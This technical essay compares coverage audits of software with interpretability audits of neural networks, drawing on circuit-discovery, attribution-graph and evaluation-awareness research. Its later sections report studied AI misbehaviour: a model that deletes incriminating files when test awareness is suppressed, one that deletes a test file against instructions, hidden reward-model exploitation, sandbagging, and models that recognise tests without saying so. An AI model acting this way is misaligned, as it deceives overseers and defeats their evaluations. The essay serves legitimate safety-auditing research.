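| Find a working circuit and one component it can't lose, for one input | efficient method exists |

Anyone can check a proposed circuit on a single input by running it, but no known method efficiently finds a small circuit for that input in every case. Checking that a circuit works for all inputs is itself hard. The difficulty remains for shallow networks and under the standard forms of approximation. Counting circuits is also hard, so an auditor who has found one and wants to know whether it is unique has no efficient general way to count the alternatives.

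The easy problem in the last row asks for a *quasi-minimal* circuit, which may contain many unnecessary components. An algorithm can find one by removing components in a fixed order and using binary search to locate the point where the output changes, which takes about 10 tests for 1,000 components. Adolfi and colleagues argue that ACDC and similar methods are well suited to this easier problem, which would explain why they sometimes give interesting results but often include unnecessary components.

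These are worst-case results, so trained networks could be easier. Adolfi and colleagues consider this possible but think the evidence so far suggests otherwise. Exhaustive tests also remain practical for small groups, such as Yavuz's groups of 12 neurons, but the same test on 40 neurons would involve about 1.1 trillion subsets.

### Circuits with proofs

Hadad and colleagues use a solver to prove that a circuit stays close to the full network for every input in a small region around chosen examples. They connect the network and the circuit to the same input and use the solver to check whether the relevant outputs can differ by more than a set amount. They remove a component only if the solver proves that the outputs can't differ by more than that amount.

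They compared this with a method that tests only the examples themselves. Each circuit explains three examples, and the table gives averages:

| Task | Components in the network | Size without proof | Share that held across the region | Size with proof | Time with proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 31 neurons | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 48 filters | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
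| CIFAR-10 photographs | 72 filters | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Aircraft taxiing | 8 filters | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

A *filter* is a group of neurons that looks for the same pattern in different parts of an image. The method without proof took less than a second, but most of its circuits failed somewhere in the region. The circuits with proof all held throughout the region and were only slightly larger. The networks are tiny by current standards, and Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that solvers can't yet handle the most advanced models.

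A second type of proof guarantees that the circuit's output stays close to the network's for a whole range of values substituted for the removed components. For the photographs, these circuits kept an average of 65.6 of the 72 filters, so they do little to narrow down which filters matter.

Neither proof shows that a circuit is unique. The circuit found depends on the order in which the method tries to remove components, so another order could give a different circuit with an equally valid proof. Hadad and colleagues can guarantee that no group of components in a circuit is unnecessary only if any values that components can take separately can also occur together. The patched runs of the two-neuron network discussed earlier showed that it violates this condition.

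*Certified Circuits* (2026) uses random changes to the dataset to make the choice of components provably stable under a limited number of edits. An auditor can then be more confident that a small change in the examples wouldn't produce a different circuit, but a different discovery method still might.

### When equivalent explanations matter

If several explanations are equally accurate, an auditor might accept any of them, but would have to test whether their circuits are functionally equivalent. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found that circuits with different structures performed identical functions in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. However, *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), which examines what happens when an organization files a circuit as evidence, found that the circuits it studied were not functionally interchangeable.

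Even when two readings of the nested ifs are exactly equivalent, the choice between them changes the coverage that a tool reports partway through testing, but not the tests it finally requires.

The difference is larger for the two descriptions by Geiger and colleagues. Suppose an auditor requires evidence that each internal variable can affect the output. Under the first description, a tester can meet this requirement for B1 by changing A1 while holding the other inputs fixed. Under the second, no test can meet it for D1, because nothing uses D1. The auditor would record the requirement as met under the first description and impossible to meet under the second, although both describe the same system.

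The choice also matters if the network changes later. In the toy network, v1 alone predicts every output correctly, so an auditor might monitor only v1. If further training made v2 always false, the output would be wrong whenever x1 was true. The monitor would show nothing unusual, because v1 would still equal x2.

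## What an audit of internal conditions could report

An auditor who can't establish that a recovered structure is the network's own can still state exactly what each experiment showed. The three questions that Weiss and Schulz ask about compiled code, together with their separate entries for unresolved and excluded obligations, suggest a form for this:

| Field | Compiled program | Neural network |
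|---|---|---|
| Observed | a valid trace of the run | the model version, the prompts and the activations recorded |
| Attributed | branches assigned to a source condition | activity assigned to a named condition, with the evidence for the name |
| Shown to matter | an independence pair | an intervention on the condition that changes the output, with controls |
| Unresolved | obligations without an attributable branch | activity that the method can't explain |
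| Excluded | conditions that no input can reach | parts of the network outside the method's scope |
| Total | the conditions in the source | no agreed list |

The first field is easier to fill in for a network than for a traced program, because anyone with the network's weights can record every activation. The other fields are harder, and the last is the hardest.

### Attribution graphs

The closest existing practice is the *attribution graph*, a diagram of the steps that lead a language model from one prompt to one output token. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, explain how they build these graphs at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models:

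1. Train a dictionary of sparse features to imitate the model's feed-forward blocks. Each feature reads the model's internal state at one layer and contributes to the predicted outputs of that layer and all later ones.
2. Replace the feed-forward blocks with these predictions.
3. For the chosen prompt, freeze the attention weights and normalization factors at their values in the original run. Add whatever the dictionary failed to predict as a fixed correction, so that the output matches the original exactly.
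4. Draw a node for each active feature, input token, correction and likely output token. Calculate how much each node adds to the later ones. With the other parts frozen, the input to a feature is simply the sum of these contributions.
5. Remove the nodes and edges that have little influence on the output.

In one example, a small 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph has three main paths, which start at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each path leads to features that promote the word's first letter in the right position, then to features that promote "DAG".

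The corrections from step 3 appear in the graph as *error nodes*. An error node feeds into later nodes but has no incoming edges and no interpretation. It keeps the unexplained part visible, as an unresolved obligation does in a coverage report.

Sometimes almost all of the computation is unexplained. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused when a user wrote a request for malware in scrambled spelling. Ameisen and colleagues couldn't trace what had activated the refusal features, because nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes.

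They measure the explained share in several ways. The strictest test leaves out the corrections and lets the dictionary's errors accumulate. With the largest dictionary for the 18-layer model, the most likely next token matched the original model's on 50 percent of prompts. The test used only prompts that the model completed correctly with less than 80 percent confidence, so easy predictions didn't inflate the result.

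Two other scores use the graph with its error nodes. The *completeness score* is the share of the inputs to important nodes that doesn't come from error nodes. The *replacement score* counts only influence that can be traced back to the prompt. Suppose an output gets 80 percent of its input from one feature and the rest from an error node, and the feature gets 80 percent of its input from the prompt and the rest from another error node. The completeness score is then 0.80, and the replacement score is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. In a real graph that Ameisen and colleagues present as representative, the scores were 0.80 and 0.61.

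Making a graph small enough to read lowers the scores further. For another acronym, the completeness score was 0.87 for a graph with 236 nodes and 0.70 for the default version with 55 nodes.

Even a complete graph would describe the imitation, which may work differently from the original model. Ameisen and colleagues therefore suppressed features in the original model and compared the effects with the graph's predictions. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect. Predictions of whole activation patterns were reasonably good one layer after the intervention but got much worse over later layers. An edge in a graph is therefore evidence for attribution, and it belongs under "shown to matter" only after an intervention on the original model confirms it.

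### Why the total is the hardest entry

A tool can count the conditions in a program because a programmer wrote them down, but the number of candidate conditions in a network depends on the method used to find them. Ameisen and colleagues trained dictionaries of 300,000 to 10 million features on the same 18-layer model. If an auditor showed that 3,000 features mattered, that would be 1 percent of the smallest dictionary but 0.03 percent of the largest.

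A larger dictionary adds missing conditions to the list, but it may also divide existing ones. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve. The features also became more specific as the dictionary grew. An auditor could therefore list "about to say *during*" as one condition or as many. The researchers grouped related features by hand in their graphs, so the count also depends on their judgement.

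Two methods can also disagree about whether a condition is present. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a coding task in which the model deleted a test file despite instructions not to modify test files. Dictionary features indicated deliberate rule-breaking, but none represented a grader. A second tool, which translates activations into sentences, produced text about grading on roughly 10 percent of the tokens. Anthropic trusts the second tool here and suspects that the dictionary was too small. An audit that used only the dictionary would have left the condition about grading out of its total.

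Scores based on error nodes use influence on the output as the total, so they don't require counting features. But this total also leaves out some steps, such as those that happen in the attention weights, which the method freezes. For example, when Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "B" to a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph attributes the answer to a feature that is active on text following "(b)", but doesn't show how the model selected 1945. The missing step isn't an error node, so it doesn't lower either score.

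The graph also omits inactive features by default, even though an answer may depend on a feature being off. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features that familiar names suppress. Leaving such items out of a coverage report would be like removing unattributed obligations from the total, which Weiss and Schulz rule out. An auditor should list frozen attention and inactive features as exclusions next to any score.

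### One condition that matters for safety

Developers assume that a model's behaviour in tests predicts its behaviour in use. The assumption fails if the model behaves well only when it detects a test, so auditors want to know whether "this is a test" is one of the conditions its good behaviour depends on.

What a model says is a poor guide to whether it has recognized a test. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites tests of Claude Opus 4.6 by the UK AI Security Institute, in which the model correctly identified evaluations 80 percent of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3 percent of interactions. For its predecessor, the figures were 72 and 11 percent. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) therefore measures separately whether a model represents a test, mentions it and is influenced by it.

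Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, from 2025, reports an experiment on the third. The researchers chose 14 directions in the model's activations that seemed related to recognizing tests. Ten were dictionary features, such as "fake or suspicious content". The other four were differences between the activations for paired prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". The researchers then suppressed one direction at a time while the model responded to situations that tempt it to misbehave:

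| Evaluation | Responses mentioning a test, unaltered | Misaligned actions, unaltered | Misaligned actions, direction suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 invented temptations | over 80% | 0 | 0 to 8–9% |
| 50 chances to sabotage research | 100% | 0 | up to a few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0 | 0 |

In one of the invented temptations, the model works for a company, has been leaking the company's techniques, and can delete the evidence before a compliance scan. The unaltered model refuses to delete anything and doesn't mention a test, but it deletes the files when one direction is suppressed.

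These two runs resemble an independence pair because the prompt stayed the same, the researchers changed one internal value, and the outcome changed. The pair is evidence that the model's good behaviour in this situation depended on whatever the direction represents. But several assumptions behind MC/DC are still uncertain here.

**An audit could report whether only one condition changed.** A direction might combine recognition of tests with something else, such as ethical caution. Anthropic considers this unlikely because neither the paired prompts nor the features refer to good or bad behaviour, but can't rule it out. A strong push in any direction might also disturb the model's reasoning. The researchers checked this by suppressing ten random dictionary features, which produced no misaligned actions. This is a good control for the ten test-recognition features, since all the features had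 the same strength. It is a weaker control for the four directions from paired prompts, whose strengths varied. The file-deletion example used one of those four.

Later results show why the choice of control matters. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic used control directions from unrelated sentence pairs, such as a train arriving and a train leaving. Suppressing these had smaller effects than suppressing the strongest test-related direction. AISI researchers tried the same approach on GLM-5, an open-weight model, in a scenario where the model can blackmail someone. Directions from unrelated pairs, such as sentences about the placement of a book, reportedly changed the blackmail rate as much as the test-related ones did. The source for this is Smith, *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, an AI-generated news summary, so it is weak evidence about the size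 of the effect. If the report is right, the GLM-5 runs don't show that test awareness caused the change in behaviour.

**An audit could report whether a condition has the right name.** *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) found that strengthening directions related to scheming in GPT-OSS-20b made the model more aware of being evaluated, but strengthening directions related to sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, did so about as much. An auditor who had tried only the scheming directions might have concluded that scheming was responsible. Under Weiss and Schulz's rule for compiled code, "Do not infer through an absent distinction", the name would be unresolved.

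An audit could report whether the altered state occurs naturally, since suppressing "this is a test" may not put a model in the state it has in real use. Anthropic looked for the same relationship in 1,000 unaltered responses from an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5. Among responses that didn't mention a test, the strength of four test-related features predicted which were misaligned better than chance, but only weakly.

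Even with the most effective direction, the model still behaved acceptably on more than 90 of the 100 invented temptations. Recognizing a test and considering the action wrong might each be enough to make the model refuse, so the second reason could mask the loss of the first. The result would also be the same if test awareness were irrelevant to those prompts, or if the intervention failed to remove it. To distinguish these cases, a researcher would have to suppress the two reasons separately and together.

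Sonnet 4.5 with its test-related directions suppressed did at least as well as the earlier Claude Sonnet 4 unaltered, which had a misalignment rate of about 11 percent on the invented temptations. Anthropic concludes that recognizing tests accounts for only part of the improvement. It adds that this effect doesn't require scheming, since recognizing a test might simply remind a model of its ethical principles.

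For the invented temptations, the proposed form would look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Observed | responses to 100 prompts, unaltered and with each of 14 directions suppressed |
| Attributed | 14 directions labelled as related to test awareness, with uncertain names |
| Shown to matter | some directions, on at most 8–9% of prompts; ten random features had no such effect |
| Unresolved | other content in the directions; hidden second reasons for refusing |
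| Excluded | garbled responses |
| Total | unknown |

### Later system cards

Anthropic repeated the experiment on an early version of Mythos Preview, using three directions from paired prompts. Suppressing them moderately increased misaligned behaviour, mostly cooperation with users who wanted to misuse the model, but had little effect on power-seeking or self-preservation. The released model was a later version, so an auditor would have to justify applying the result to it, just as a software team must when it measures coverage on a different build from the one it ships.

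The same system card has better evidence on how often the condition occurs. Anthropic looked for signs of test awareness in the model's own statements and in the output of the tool that translates activations into sentences. It found them in 7.6 percent of the model's turns in simulated audits, and another 9.4 percent were ambiguous. In about 2,700 turns of real coding work inside the company, only seven had such signs. But a second detector, based on paired prompts, agreed only weakly with the first, so these rates depend on the method too.

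For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, Anthropic reports the share of audit transcripts in which internal evidence connects test awareness to a concrete choice the model made. An AI investigator with access to the model's internals reviews each transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10, where 6 or more means that the evidence shows this connection. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), the share was 43 percent, up from 36 percent for Claude Opus 5.5.

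cheema objects that the system card gives little or no estimate of how much this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The objection is sound. A judge who sees a connection in a transcript has attributed a choice to a condition, but only a comparison with the condition removed could show that the choice would have been different. The 43 percent therefore belongs under "attributed".

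### Audits with a known answer

Researchers can check an audit method by planting a behaviour in a model and seeing whether the method finds it. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, Hua (2026) trained a model to write type hints, which are notes in Python code about a variable's data type, more often in tests than in deployment. Suppressing test awareness made the model behave in tests as it would in deployment. The direction used to suppress it came from the model before this training, so it wasn't fitted to the planted behaviour. Sonnet 4.5 lacks this comparison because nobody knows how it would act if the temptations were real. But type hints are a harmless habit that training tied to one cue, and a naturally learned behaviour may depend on several.

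Hua's experiment tests a method on a behaviour the researchers already know about, whereas in an *auditing game* the auditors don't know what they are looking for. *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* describes a game that Anthropic ran in 2025. One group trained a model to exploit the known biases of the systems that score its answers, and to conceal this aim. Three of four auditing teams discovered the aim. The fourth was the only one without access to the model's weights and training data. The successful teams combined sparse autoencoders with searches of the training data and ordinary questioning, so their success doesn't measure how well the internal methods work alone. In a later test on the same model, an AI agent found the aim in 13 percent of its attempts, and in 42 percent when another agent combined the findings of many investigations.

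In December 2025, AISI published a harder game that tested ten methods for detecting *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* reports that the auditors couldn't reliably distinguish sandbagging models from ordinary ones. Methods that used only outputs failed because the sandbagging models imitated weaker models convincingly. Methods that used internal activations were more promising but raised false alarms. Further training on a correct example brought back the hidden ability, but it sometimes improved ordinary models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging.

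An audit report could report results like these as the method's detection and false-alarm rates on planted cases. The rates apply to behaviours similar to the planted ones, and nobody can draw a representative sample of the hidden behaviours that real models might have.

### What aviation authorities ask of learned components

Aviation authorities have the same problem with the total and mostly avoid it by asking for other evidence. EASA's concept paper on machine learning (second issue, 2024) proposes *learning assurance*, in which developers define the conditions in which the component will operate, show that their data represent those conditions, document the training, and verify the trained model's performance and robustness. Conventional software standards still apply to the code that runs the model. In late 2025 EASA opened a consultation on detailed specifications for trustworthy AI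 that build on this work.

The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance distinguishes *learned* systems, which don't change once in service, from *learning* systems, which continue to change. It recommends gaining experience with lower-risk uses first. The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE have been drafting ARP6983/ED-324, a joint process standard for aviation products that use machine learning.

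Testers can count operating conditions once engineers have written them down, just as they can count the decisions in source code. For a component that detects runways, engineers might specify four times of day, three levels of visibility and five ranges of distance, which makes 60 combinations. A tester can then report how many of the 60 the data cover. But a network could pass in all 60 by recognizing the buildings beside the runways in its data, and then fail at an airport without them. To check whether the network relies on the buildings, a tester would have to change them in the images or change the activations that represent them.
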